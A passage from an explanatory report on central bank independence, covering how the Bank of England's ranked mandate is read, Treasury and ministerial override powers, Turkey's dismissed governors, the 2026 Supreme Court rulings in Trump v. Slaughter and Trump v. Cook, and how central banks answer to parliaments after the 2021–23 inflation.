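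The Treasury's choice has limits, though nobody has tested them in court. The same Lords committee thought that inflation in high single figures could not count as price stability, even if the Treasury defined it that way in the remit. Salib and Ghazaleh think a 4% target would be lawful. They also argue that the Treasury could not use the remit to rank jobs equally with price stability, because Parliament put price stability first.

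Central banks that set their own inflation target and those that are given one by a minister have both ended up at about 2%. Who sets the target has so far affected its size less than how it is interpreted, including whether the bank should make up for past misses and whether 1% inflation is as bad as 3%.

### What a ranked goal leaves undecided

In Britain, the words "subject to that" are supposed to settle conflicts between prices and jobs. Salib and Ghazaleh describe two ways to read them. On the narrow reading, the Bank considers growth and employment only when it chooses how to keep prices stable. On the broad reading, it may also act purely to support the government's economic policy, as long as this doesn't harm price stability. They prefer the broad reading, and the European Central Bank's lawyers have reached a similar view of the treaty. In 1999 the Lords committee asked the chancellor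 to state definitively what the words meant, but it never received an answer that did so.

Both readings put price stability first if the two goals conflict, but the Act sets no deadline for achieving it. This leaves the central bankers much of the choice between inflation and unemployment that the ranking seemed to take away. If inflation is at 5%, the committee could bring it back to 2% within a year by causing a sharp recession, or take three years and spare many jobs. Either way, it would be putting price stability first. Alistair Darling, then a Treasury minister, told Parliament in 1998 that after a violent shock the committee would have to consider growth and employment when deciding how long to take.

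The Treasury could set a deadline in its remit, but since 2011 it has asked for price stability over "the medium term", without giving a date, and has told the committee to explain the trade-offs it makes. New Zealand puts "medium term" in the law itself. A charter between its finance minister and governor also requires the committee to say when it expects inflation to return to the middle of the target range, and why.

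This flexibility narrows the gap between the single and dual mandates. Mervyn King said in 2012, as governor of the Bank of England, that the two kinds of central bank had converged in practice. A bank with a dual mandate has a numerical inflation target, and a bank that puts price stability first can still protect jobs by bringing inflation back to target slowly. The ranking of goals should matter most when a shock lasts so long that the bank cannot wait for it to pass.

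Legislatures also leave the choice of tools open. Neither the British Act nor the European treaties define monetary policy. When opposition MPs asked for a definition in 1997, a Treasury minister replied that nobody could give a precise one, and the government wanted a law that could adapt.

From 2009 the Bank of England used that freedom for quantitative easing, in which it creates money to buy bonds, mostly government debt. This lowers interest rates, which can raise inflation when it is too low. But it also makes government borrowing cheaper, and the law forbids the Bank to finance the government directly. The purchases are legal because the Bank buys from investors in pursuit of its monetary policy objectives, so their legality depends partly on the Bank's purpose. When the purchases grew rapidly during the Covid-19 pandemic, some investors suspected that the real purpose was to fund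 the government, which the Bank denied. Courts have tended to defer to central banks on such questions, so a broad legal term leaves the agency considerable power to decide how far its powers extend.

### Powers to override the central bank

Section 19 of the Bank of England Act lets the Treasury temporarily take back control of monetary policy. The Treasury must first consult the governor and be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it to act. It then issues an order, which takes effect at once but lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. Long parliamentary breaks do not count toward the 28 days, but no order can last more than three months. Section 19 does not forbid the Treasury from issuing another order. While in force, an order suspends the Bank's legal duty to maintain price stability.

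The Act does not define "extreme economic circumstances". When MPs asked for examples, the minister said that Britain's forced exit from the European exchange rate system in 1992 would probably not have qualified. An event like the Gulf War might, he said, because of its effect on oil supplies. The Treasury itself judges whether the test is met, and Salib and Ghazaleh expect a court would be reluctant to disagree.

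Canada's finance minister can override the central bank even without a crisis. If they disagree about policy, the minister can consult the governor, get the cabinet's formal approval and issue a written directive that the bank must obey. The directive must be specific, apply for a stated period and appear in the official gazette. Parliament sees it but does not have to approve it.

Australia recently debated whether its treasurer should be able to overrule the central bank at all, as section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act allows. An independent review recommended in 2023 that Parliament repeal the power, and the government included the repeal in a bill with other reforms. Opponents of the repeal wanted an elected minister to keep the final say. In 2024 the Greens, whose votes could help the government pass the bill in the Senate, asked the treasurer to use the power to cut interest rates, and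 he refused. Parliament passed the other reforms that November but kept the override, which no treasurer had ever used.

The Treasury has never used section 19 either, but British history suggests that an unused power can still have a large effect. From 1946 the Treasury had a general power to direct the Bank in the public interest. It never issued a direction, yet the chancellor controlled interest rates until 1997, because the Bank's officials knew the Treasury could formally order them to comply if they refused.

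The Bank could also use this threat against the Treasury. Salib and Ghazaleh cite the historian Harold James, who found that Bank officials thought their governor would have to resign if the Treasury issued a direction. They sometimes dared the Treasury to issue one, because ministers would then have had to take public responsibility for the policy and explain the resignation.

The 1998 Act removed the general power over monetary policy and left only section 19. This should make everyday pressure less effective, because a chancellor who wants a quarter-point cut before an election cannot credibly threaten to declare an economic emergency and ask both Houses to approve it.

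The threat of an override is more credible in a real emergency, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it influenced the Bank. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's adviser at the start of the pandemic, later told MPs that officials had discussed emergency powers to make the Bank buy government debt. The chancellor denied that he or Treasury officials had attended meetings about using the override. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said he had not heard anyone discuss it, and that suspending the goal of price stability would have been "a catastrophic mistake".

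The Bank bought large amounts of debt anyway, and said it did so to meet its inflation target. That may well be true, since the economy was collapsing and inflation was low. But a central bank trying to avoid an override would have done the same, like the banker in Lohmann's model. The lack of any override so far is therefore weak evidence that the power to override has had no influence.

### Financial stability, a goal without a number

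Most central banks also try to prevent financial crises. Parliament did not give the Bank of England a legal objective for this in 1998, and the government rejected an attempt to add one. The Bank received one only after the crisis of 2007–08. Its objective is now to "protect and enhance" the stability of the financial system, and a second committee, the Financial Policy Committee, pursues that goal. Like the monetary policy mandate, the committee's mandate makes support for the government's economic policy a secondary goal, but it has no equivalent of the 2% inflation target.

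In his April 2026 speech at Columbia University, *Central bank independence – in need of further thinking*, Bailey argued that no single number could capture financial stability. It depends on many things, including how much capital banks hold, how much investors borrow and how closely financial firms depend on one another. The line between acceptable risk and potential instability is also hard to draw. He defined financial stability as the absence of something, and said that success "comes when nothing happens".

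Success of that kind is hard to measure. Suppose the chance of a crisis each year is 5% under good regulation and 10% under bad. A country would then have about a 60% chance of going ten years without a crisis under good regulation, and 35% under bad. Ten years without a crisis are therefore weak evidence of which kind a country has, whereas inflation statistics are published every month. A legislature that wanted AI systems to avoid rare disasters would face the same difficulty.

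Governments delegate financial regulation for a reason similar to the one for interest rates. They want a stable financial system but may be tempted to relax the rules to encourage lending and growth. Bailey thinks delegation is a "less robust contract" here because the law cannot fully specify the task and the result is hard to measure. An interest rate affects the whole economy, while financial rules often impose costs on particular firms, which then lobby against them. Each rule may look unnecessary on its own, even if the financial system needs the whole set.

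As memories of a crisis fade, lobbying also increases and warnings lose their force, even though quiet years are the best time for banks to build up their defences. Bailey once quoted the economist Hyman Minsky on the tendency to believe that a new era has arrived. When someone in the audience politely suggested that it was time to retire Minsky, Bailey took this as proof of that tendency.

A weak financial system can also make it harder to control inflation. Isabel Schnabel, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, warned in *The quiet erosion of central bank independence* that deregulation could force central banks to put financial stability ahead of price stability. For example, a central bank may hesitate to raise rates, even when inflation is too high, if doing so might bring down several large banks. British remits partly allow for this conflict by letting the Monetary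 Policy Committee leave inflation away from target temporarily to take account of the Financial Policy Committee's actions.

Bailey's proposed solution is to put both goals under a single purpose, the value of money. Price stability protects what a pound can buy. Financial stability would mean, at least in part, that a pound in one bank account is always worth the same as a pound in another. People can trust this only if banks are sound and customers can exchange their deposits for money issued by the central bank.

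This gives financial stability a clearer purpose but not a useful target. Deposits usually keep their full value until a bank is close to failing, so an official who watched only that value would learn of the danger too late. The definition may also be too narrow. Deposits could remain safe while frightened banks stopped lending to sound businesses, and Bailey accepts that stable money may not be enough to keep essential financial services running. He leaves open how much responsibility an independent central bank should have for those services.

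## How central bankers are protected from politicians

A clear goal is of little use if a minister can dismiss the officials who pursue it, so most central bank laws include several protections, each against a different kind of pressure. Chief Justice John Roberts described the main American protections in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling on whether the president could fire a Federal Reserve governor.

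### Terms, dismissal, money and votes

The Federal Reserve Board has seven governors. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and each serves a 14-year term. One term ends every two years, so a president can expect to fill two seats in four years, too few for a majority. Governors who have served a full term cannot be reappointed, so they don't need to please whoever will be president when it ends. The chair is more exposed to political pressure, because that post lasts only four years and the president can renew it. The governor of the Bank of England serves a single eight-year term for this reason.

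Staggered terms work less well when governors leave early. In August 2025 Adriana Kugler resigned from the Board some months before her term ended. President Donald Trump gave her seat to Stephen Miran, his chief White House economist, who took unpaid leave from that job instead of giving it up. A president who can make governors want to leave will fill more than the two seats that normally open during a four-year presidential term.

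For-cause removal, which allows dismissal only for reasons such as misconduct, stops a president from firing a governor over a vote the president dislikes. The protection is weak if the president alone decides what counts as cause, because any accusation is then enough. The Federal Reserve Act uses only the words "for cause", without listing causes or describing a procedure. Justice Clarence Thomas points out in his dissent in the Supreme Court case that Congress dropped the words by accident in 1933 and put them back in 1935.

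The Federal Reserve also sets its own budget and funds it mainly from interest on the bonds it owns, so Congress cannot pressure it to lower interest rates by threatening to cut its staff. But spending that no legislature has approved is easy to attack as extravagant, as the White House did in 2025 over a renovation of the Federal Reserve's headquarters that was expected to cost about $2.5 billion.

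Bans on lending to the government protect central bankers from the oldest political pressure, which is to create money to pay for government spending. Roberts recalls that the Continental Congress printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. The European treaties now forbid central banks to give governments overdrafts or to buy debt directly from them. Quantitative easing is a possible way around such a ban, because the central bank buys the same bonds from investors instead.

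Committee voting means that a politician who wins over one official gains only one vote. Twelve people vote on American interest rates: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and four of the other eleven regional bank presidents, who take turns. The president of the United States does not appoint the regional bank presidents. But the governors hold a majority of the votes, and Thomas notes that the original law let the Board suspend or remove the regional banks' officers. Four loyal governors, a majority of the Board, could therefore put pressure on the five voters who were meant to be out of the White House's reach.

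A committee also offers little protection if a president can dismiss its members one at a time, so its value as a safeguard depends largely on whether the rules on removal hold.

### Turkey's dismissed governors

Turkey had most of these protections on paper. A 2001 law made price stability the central bank's main goal, let the bank choose its own policy and barred it from lending to the treasury. In 2018 Turkey moved to a presidential system, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gained the power to appoint the governor by decree. Erdoğan believes that high interest rates cause inflation, while most economists think they reduce it.

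In July 2019 President Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed the central bank's governor, Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the policy rate at 24%. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut it to 8.25% within a year, and Erdoğan replaced him in November 2020 after the lira had fallen sharply. Naci Ağbal then raised the rate to 19%. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase.

His successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, started cutting the policy rate that September, with inflation near 20%, and had it down to 14% by December. The lira collapsed, which made imports much more expensive. By October 2022 the rate was 10.5% and official inflation was about 85%.

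Energy prices were rising everywhere in 2022, so the rate cuts do not explain all of Turkey's inflation. But the euro area faced the same energy shock, and its inflation peaked at under 11%. After his re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed officials who raised the interest rate from 8.5% to 50% in less than a year. Inflation was still above 40% at the end of 2024.

The bank was independent by law throughout, so an index that scored only statutes would have missed most of what happened. The episode also tests the reply to McCallum that independence at least makes interference slow and visible. Erdoğan's dismissals were highly visible, and the lira fell as soon as markets reopened after he dismissed Ağbal. But they were not slow, because each required only a decree. Lenders and shopkeepers could protect themselves by expecting more inflation, which made inflation worse.

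### The American conflict of 2025 and 2026

Trump spent much of 2025 demanding that the Federal Reserve lower interest rates, while also testing how far he could go in firing the heads of other independent agencies. In March he dismissed the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC's statute allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Trump claimed none of these and told the two commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

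In the Federal Reserve's first 111 years, no president tried to fire one of its governors. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter online that accused Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of mortgage fraud. Less than half an hour later President Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" Five days later he wrote to tell her he was removing her for cause.

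The accusation concerned two mortgages from the summer of 2021, before Cook joined the Board. According to Thomas's dissent, Cook borrowed $203,000 for a property in Michigan and, 14 days later, $540,000 for one in Georgia, and each time agreed to make the property her main home for a year. Lenders often charge less for a mortgage on a main home. The Associated Press' *Supreme Court says Fed’s Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that Cook has denied the allegations. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the record did not include the mortgage documents.

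Once Miran joined the Board in September, three of its seven governors were Trump appointees. Replacing Cook, whose term was due to run until 2038, would have given Trump a majority.

Cook sued on 28 August. Twelve days later a district court ordered the Federal Reserve to let her keep working while the case continued. An appeals court refused to suspend the order, and the government then asked the Supreme Court to do so. The justices put off a decision and heard arguments in January 2026, so Cook went on voting.

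Shortly before that hearing, on 11 January 2026, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell announced that the Justice Department had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas. He said the department had threatened him with a criminal indictment over his testimony to a Senate committee about the renovation of the Fed's headquarters. Powell called the renovation a pretext and said the real reason was that the Fed had set interest rates on its own judgement instead of following the president's preferences. Trump said he had known nothing about the Justice Department's actions.

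For-cause removal rules restrict only dismissal, so they do not protect officials from criminal investigation. An investigation can still make an official consider the personal consequences of a vote. In this case, the resistance came from the Senate. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the committee that examines nominees, said he would oppose anyone Trump chose for the Federal Reserve until the matter was resolved.

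On 30 January Trump announced that he would nominate Kevin Warsh as the next chair. Warsh had been a governor from 2006 to 2011, and had since argued for lower rates and for "regime change" at the Federal Reserve. Powell's term as chair ended in May, and Warsh succeeded him. Appointing a chair is the ordinary, lawful way for a president to influence monetary policy, and it gave Warsh one of the twelve votes on interest rates. Powell's separate term as a governor ran until January 2028, so he could stay on the Board after his term as chair ended.

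### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court decided both firing cases on 29 June 2026, and Roberts wrote both majority opinions.

The American Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court took this to include the power to fire the officials who carry out the law. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission, whose work it described as partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress relied on that exception to protect the heads of many other agencies from dismissal. The legal essay *A President Unbound* notes that one of the Court's reasons, repeated in 1988, was that a president who could fire commissioners at will would have a "coercive influence" over a body meant to be independent.

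In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Roberts reasoned that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. The FTC does this when it writes binding rules, hears its own cases against companies and sues for penalties, some of them in the billions of dollars. Roberts argued that the president must be able to dismiss the officials who carry out the law, because voters hold the president responsible for how they do it. The Court in 1935 had worried that the power to dismiss would give the president a coercive influence over agencies, but on Roberts's view that influence is how voters keep control. He added that protecting an agency from the president does not free it from politics, because it often becomes more dependent on Congress.

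Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Her dissent lists the agencies whose protections are now in doubt, the National Law Review reports. The ruling left the five-seat FTC with two commissioners, both from the president's party. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) notes that the Court did not directly address lower-ranking officers and civil servants, but made it possible to argue that the president may remove them too.

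The majority left open an exception for offices that only investigate and inform Congress, because they might not exercise executive power at all. Roberts also declined to rule on the Federal Reserve, which the Court had earlier suggested might have a unique historical role.

### *Trump v. Cook*

In Cook's case the government did not dispute that Congress could protect Federal Reserve governors, but it argued that the protection was very weak. It said courts could not review the president's decision that there was "cause" to fire a governor. If they could, it argued, cause could be any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. It also argued that even an unlawfully fired governor could not stay in office while the case went on.

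The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments by five votes to four, because accepting any of them would in effect have let the president fire governors at will. Roberts noted that any past misstep could then become a pretext for removal, and that a governor would know this when deciding how to vote.

Cook had argued that "cause" covered only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the job, so nothing she did before joining the Board could count. The Court rejected that too. It said that the threshold is "substantial" and that a judge should consider how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main question is whether the misconduct shows the person is unfit for the job or the president just wants someone more agreeable. This still leaves judges a lot of discretion, and mortgage fraud could well be relevant to the duties of someone who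 regulates banks.

The Court did not decide whether it was. It ruled for Cook because Trump had not given her a proper chance to respond. A governor is entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for doing so. A social media post calling for Cook's resignation provided none of these. The president need not meet the governor or hold a trial, and an exchange of letters would be enough.

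Trump can therefore try again by sending Cook the mortgage documents, considering her reply and dismissing her a second time. The courts would then have to decide whether he had cause. After the ruling he promised "appropriate action immediately", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The judgment protects governors mainly by slowing their removal and requiring the president to show evidence, constraints that Erdoğan did not face in Turkey.

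### The dispute over history

The two rulings are hard to reconcile because the Federal Reserve writes binding rules for banks and punishes those that break them, much as the FTC does for other companies. Thomas argued that protecting governors from removal was unconstitutional, although the government had not raised the point, and Roberts responded with a historical argument.

In Roberts's account, Congress learned from the worthless currency of the Revolutionary War that it had to "tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to someone else. It chartered the Bank of North America, then the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the First Bank, wanted private directors because he thought even a suspicion of political control would destroy trust in it. His worry was an early version of the time inconsistency problem.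 President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832, and the country went through repeated banking panics before Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve continues a tradition, as old as the Constitution, of keeping monetary policy away from politicians.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the opinion and added a practical reason. If the Court had left the question open after *Slaughter*, nobody would have known whether the president could fire several governors at once, and Kavanaugh did not want to risk turmoil in the American and world economies.

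Thomas replied that the early banks had no government power to protect. They provided banking services to the government but did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or rescue them in a crisis. Paul Warburg, whom Thomas calls the architect of the Federal Reserve Act, admired the German Reichsbank and called the Act a "most radical change". The Board can now fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules, set the fees on debit-card payments and ban people from working in banking. Thomas considers these plainly executive powers, and under *Slaughter* the president must control whoever holds them.

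The other dissenters thought the Court had decided too much too early. Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch wanted to rule only on the points the lower courts had addressed. They would have suspended the order that kept Cook in office, allowing Trump to remove her while the case continued. Amy Coney Barrett also objected to settling a constitutional question that neither side had argued. She asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it.

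| Justices | Protection for FTC commissioners | Cook's position during the case | View of the Federal Reserve's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Kavanaugh | Unconstitutional | She stays | Constitutional because of its history |
| Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | Constitutional | She stays | Constitutional |
| Thomas | Unconstitutional | She goes | Unconstitutional |
| Alito, Gorsuch | Unconstitutional | She goes | The Court should not have decided |
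| Barrett | Unconstitutional | She goes | The Court should not have decided, and its reasoning was too thin |

Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule*, an essay published the week after the rulings, takes Thomas's historical criticism further. The First Bank was a private company with many foreign shareholders. Its directors were not government officials, so its independence did not limit the president's power to fire such officials. Its closest modern equivalent is therefore one of the twelve regional Reserve Banks, which are also privately owned. The Board of Governors, by contrast, is a public commission that regulates banks and makes no loans itself.

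The essay also questions the evidence that the early banks regulated anything. Roberts quotes a description of them as the "great regulating wheel" of the financial system. The First Bank affected how much money was in circulation through its own banking business, but it had no legal authority over anyone else. Hamilton also wanted the Treasury secretary, who served at the president's pleasure, to be able to inspect the First Bank. The secretary was arguably the founders' closest equivalent to today's Board.

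Roberts's own account of the Second Bank also weakens his argument. The president appointed five of the bank's 25 directors and could remove only those five, because private shareholders had chosen the other twenty. All seven of today's Federal Reserve governors are presidential appointees, so their closest precedent is the five directors the president could remove.

The critics have the stronger historical argument. Roberts is left with the practical point that monetary policy works badly when people suspect political control, which economic theory supports. But similar arguments apply to other agencies. For example, a president might be tempted to go easy on a friendly company's merger just before an election. *Slaughter* rules out such reasoning for the FTC, so Roberts needs the history to explain why the Federal Reserve should be treated differently.

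The exception also has narrow support on the Court. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh fully accept both rulings. The other three justices who voted for Cook think Congress may protect agency heads generally, and would have upheld the FTC's protection too. Replacing one of these five justices could eliminate the majority.

Even without a change of judges, the Federal Reserve's work outside monetary policy may be open to legal challenge. In a footnote, Roberts upheld its existing powers but did not suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The Just Security essay predicts that companies will use this argument against new Federal Reserve rules that have little to do with interest rates. A bank that disliked a new limit on debit-card fees, for instance, could claim that only officials whom the president can fire may set one. The essay describes how later rulings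 might remove the Board's enforcement powers first, then its power to make rules and finally its members' protection from dismissal. It also considers whether future judges might instead extend the exception to bodies such as the Federal Communications Commission, and perhaps eventually to the FTC itself.

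## How central banks answer for their decisions

Rules that protect governors from being dismissed over unpopular votes also make it hard to dismiss them over mistaken ones, so legislatures make central bankers answer for their decisions in other ways. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, here the central bank, and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The actor must tell the forum what it did and explain why. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

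### Disclosure, justification and sanction

Accountability in Bovens's sense has three parts: disclosure, justification and sanction. A central bank that only publishes its minutes is transparent but not accountable, because no particular person has to read them and respond. Bovens also requires that a sanction be possible, even if nobody ever uses it. The sanction can be informal, such as having to defend a failure on television, and someone other than the questioner can impose it.

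| Part | Tool | Bank of England | European Central Bank | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Votes and minutes | Named votes and minutes, published with the decision | A summary about four weeks later, without votes | Named votes at once, minutes three weeks later |
| Disclosure | Forecasts | Quarterly | Quarterly | Quarterly, from each policymaker |
| Justification | Regular hearings | Usually after each quarterly report | Four a year | Two a year in each house of Congress |
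| Justification | Open letter | If inflation misses the target by more than one point | None | None |
| Sanction | Reappointment | Not for the governor, but possible for outside members | Not for board members | The chair, every four years |
| Sanction | Courts | British courts | The EU's Court of Justice | Federal courts |
| Sanction | Change of the law | A majority in Parliament | Every member state | A majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate |

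The European Central Bank keeps its votes secret because the heads of the national central banks cast most of them. If Italian newspapers knew how the Italian governor had voted, politicians in Rome could demand a vote that suited Italy.

Auditors help with disclosure, but the law usually bars them from reviewing interest rate decisions. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, may not review American monetary policy. Britain's National Audit Office can examine whether the Bank of England spends its money well, but not the merits of a rate decision. The Bank has its own Independent Evaluation Office, which has examined its forecasting and bond purchases, but the office's staff come from the Bank and the Bank's board commissions its work. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023) quotes evidence from the economist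 Jagjit Chadha, who compared this arrangement to the Bank marking its own homework.

In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the chancellor justifying any miss of more than a percentage point from the inflation target. The chancellor publishes a reply, and the governor must write again if inflation is still more than a point off target three months later. The Bank went almost ten years without needing to send a letter, until Mervyn King wrote the first in April 2007, when inflation reached 3.1%.

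The penalty in Walsh's contract rises with every point of inflation, but writing a letter is about as embarrassing for the governor at 3.1% as at 11%. The letter therefore gives the governor little extra reason to bring inflation from 9% down to 8%. It is more useful for the date it gives for inflation's return to target, which anyone can check later.

The politicians who question central bankers usually can't sanction them. British MPs hold a hearing with each new member of the Monetary Policy Committee, but the chancellor chooses the outside members. The European Parliament voted against appointing Yves Mersch to the European Central Bank's board in 2012, but national governments appointed him anyway (Akbik 2025, *Is the grass really greener on the other side?*). The US Congress has more power because the Senate votes on every Federal Reserve governor and Congress can rewrite the bank's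 mandate.

### What happens in hearings

Central banks most often answer to parliaments. In a survey of 47 countries by the Bank for International Settlements, 64% of central banks were accountable to parliament and 30% to the finance minister. Fraccaroli, Giovannini and Jamet (2020) cite these figures in *Central banks in parliaments* and ask whether parliamentary hearings work. They collected transcripts of 81 hearings with the European Central Bank, 64 with the Federal Reserve and 66 with the Bank of England, starting in 1999. For each hearing, they counted words connected with prices, jobs or financial stability and divided by the length of the transcript. They measured tone similarly, by looking for positive and negative words.

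The topics discussed broadly matched the central banks' legal goals. Prices came up more often in the British and European hearings, where price stability is the primary goal, and jobs came up more often in the American ones. The tone was more negative when inflation was further from target and when the economic outlook was more uncertain. Fraccaroli and colleagues concluded that hearings are fit for purpose. That conclusion is generous, because a word count can show that politicians raised the right subject but not that they asked a difficult question or got an answer.

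Fraccaroli, Giovannini and colleagues (2023) found in *Central Banks in Parliaments* that the reaction in parliamentary hearings is stronger when inflation is above target than when it is below. A governor with a symmetric 2% target can therefore expect tougher questioning over inflation of 3% than over 1%.

Politicians also raise their own voters' problems when they question a central bank. *Political voice on monetary policy* (Ferrara, Masciandaro and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1,911 speeches by 221 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) between 1999 and 2019. MEPs are useful to study because they all question the same central bank about the same goal, while their home economies differ. Those from countries with higher unemployment spent less of their time on price stability. *Ideology and monetary policy* (Fraccaroli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2022) found that the tone of these speeches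 depended more on whether a party was for or against European integration than on whether it was left or right, so some of what looks like scrutiny of interest rates is really an argument about the European Union.

Akbik's study examines the quality of the scrutiny more directly, because she read and classified the questions. Critics of the European hearings often tell MEPs to copy Congress, and she wanted to know whether they should. She compared 1,014 questions that politicians asked the two central banks from March 2020 to March 2022, when both banks were cutting borrowing costs and buying bonds in response to Covid-19. She separated requests for information from demands that the bank justify or change its policy, and recorded how the bank responded.

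Members of Congress asked far more questions than MEPs and followed up more often, but they mostly wanted information about jobs, the economy and the Federal Reserve's decisions. MEPs more often demanded a justification or a change of priorities, especially on climate change. Akbik concludes that MEPs held their central bank to a higher standard. But demanding questions were not always about the bank's main job, which is price stability rather than climate change. Her study also covers 2021, when American inflation passed 7% while the Federal Reserve kept its policy rate near zero. Members of Congress can change the Federal Reserve's mandate, but they spent much of that year asking it for information.

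### The inflation of 2021–2023

Shortages after the pandemic pushed up prices in 2021, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then raised energy and food prices. Inflation rose far above the 2% targets of all three central banks.

| | Highest inflation | What the central bank had forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 11.1% (October 2022) | A temporary rise to 4% (August 2021) | Inflation passed 4% within months and kept rising |
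| Euro area | 10.6% (October 2022) | An average of 3.2% in 2022 (December 2021) | 8.4% |
| United States | About 7% on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, 9.1% on the consumer price index (June 2022) | 2.6% over 2022 (December 2021) | Nearly 6% |

Central bankers called the extra inflation "transitory", meaning it would pass without higher interest rates. Nobody on the Bank of England's committee voted for a rise until November 2021, when two members did, and the Bank kept Bank Rate at 0.1% until December. The Federal Reserve waited until March 2022 to raise rates, and the European Central Bank until July.

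Other forecasters made the same mistake. According to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, outside forecasters had on average expected British inflation to be 1.9% in early 2022 and 1.8% a year later. It was 7% in March 2022 and 10.1% in March 2023. The committee blamed the shocks for part of the inflation and errors in monetary policy for its persistence.

Its inquiry helps explain how the Bank went wrong. Some witnesses pointed out that the usual forecasting models assume inflation will return to target, largely because people expect it to. The economist Stephen King compared this reasoning to *Alice in Wonderland*. Andrew Bailey replied that his committee used its own judgement as well as the models when forecasting. He said the main model alone would have predicted a very rapid fall in inflation to well below 2%, and the committee had adjusted for that.

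Witnesses also complained about how the Bank treated the money supply, the total of cash and bank deposits. Its annual growth rose from 4.8% to 13.4% during 2020, yet the Bank's quarterly reports did not discuss it until August 2022. Bailey said the Bank had considered the figures and seen no matching rise in lending. This judgement may have been reasonable, but outsiders could not challenge it at the time because the Bank had not published it.

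In 2012 David Stockton, an American economist whom the Bank had asked to review its forecasting, also warned that the process had few ways to trigger a fundamental rethink. The committee needed such a rethink nine years later. Even a correct review can change little if nobody has to answer for ignoring it.

Many people demanded explanations from central banks after inflation rose. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey sent the chancellor an open letter in September 2021, after inflation reached 3.2%, and had to write another every three months while inflation stayed above 3%. He told MPs in May 2023 that the Bank had very big lessons to learn. The European Central Bank published an analysis of its own forecast errors in 2022. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell told a Senate hearing in November 2021 that it was probably time to retire the word "transitory" when describing inflation.

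To make scrutiny more regular, the peers recommended in their 2023 report that Parliament review the Bank's remit, operations and performance every five years, with help from expert staff, but not individual rate decisions. They also asked the Treasury to publish each year's remit in draft so that Parliament could discuss it before it took effect. They wanted a more varied group of economists on the Monetary Policy Committee, although some witnesses thought the committee's split votes already disproved the charge of groupthink. The Bank denied that it had acted too slowly, according to Bloomberg's *UK Lawmakers Urge 5-Yearly BOE Review After Inflation ‘Errors’*.

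A minister told the Lords that the government had no plans for an independent review of appointments and would not comment on how well the Bank had conducted monetary policy (Parallel Parliament, *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate*, 2024). When ministers respect the Bank's independence in this way, they leave Parliament to judge its performance, and Parliament can penalise the Bank only by changing the law. The inquiry that MPs opened in September 2026 is the closest so far to the broad review the peers had in mind.

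The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and he published his findings in April 2024. He found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate during the crisis, but no more so than those of comparable institutions. He also found badly outdated software and serious flaws in the main model. He recommended replacing the Bank's fan charts, which show a range of likely outcomes around one forecast, with scenarios that show what the Bank would do if its assumptions proved wrong. The Bank promised to act on all twelve recommendations. Its later decision to publish the views of each member of its Monetary Policy Committee grew out of the same reforms.

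None of the three central banks' heads lost office over the inflation. The Senate confirmed Powell for a second term in May 2022 by 80 votes to 19, a day after figures showed that consumer prices had risen by 8.3% in a year. Bailey and Christine Lagarde, the European Central Bank's president, both had single eight-year terms, so nobody had to decide whether to reappoint them. Limiting governors to one term protects them from political pressure, but it also removes the easiest way to penalise poor results, which is to refuse them a second term.

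The Bank of England lost public confidence. Before the pandemic, survey respondents satisfied with how it set interest rates to control inflation outnumbered the dissatisfied by about 30 percentage points. By August 2023 the dissatisfied were ahead by 21 points, the worst result in the survey's history. Bovens would count a damaged reputation as a consequence, and it may have helped prompt the Bernanke review. But a central bank's reputation depends on what the public notices, and people notice high prices whether or not the bank caused them.

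### The *Weiss* case

Courts can also demand reasons and strike down a decision if the reasons are inadequate, but they seldom do this to central banks. The EU's Court of Justice generally checks whether the European Central Bank followed proper procedure and leaves the economics to the bank. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was less deferential in the *Weiss* case.

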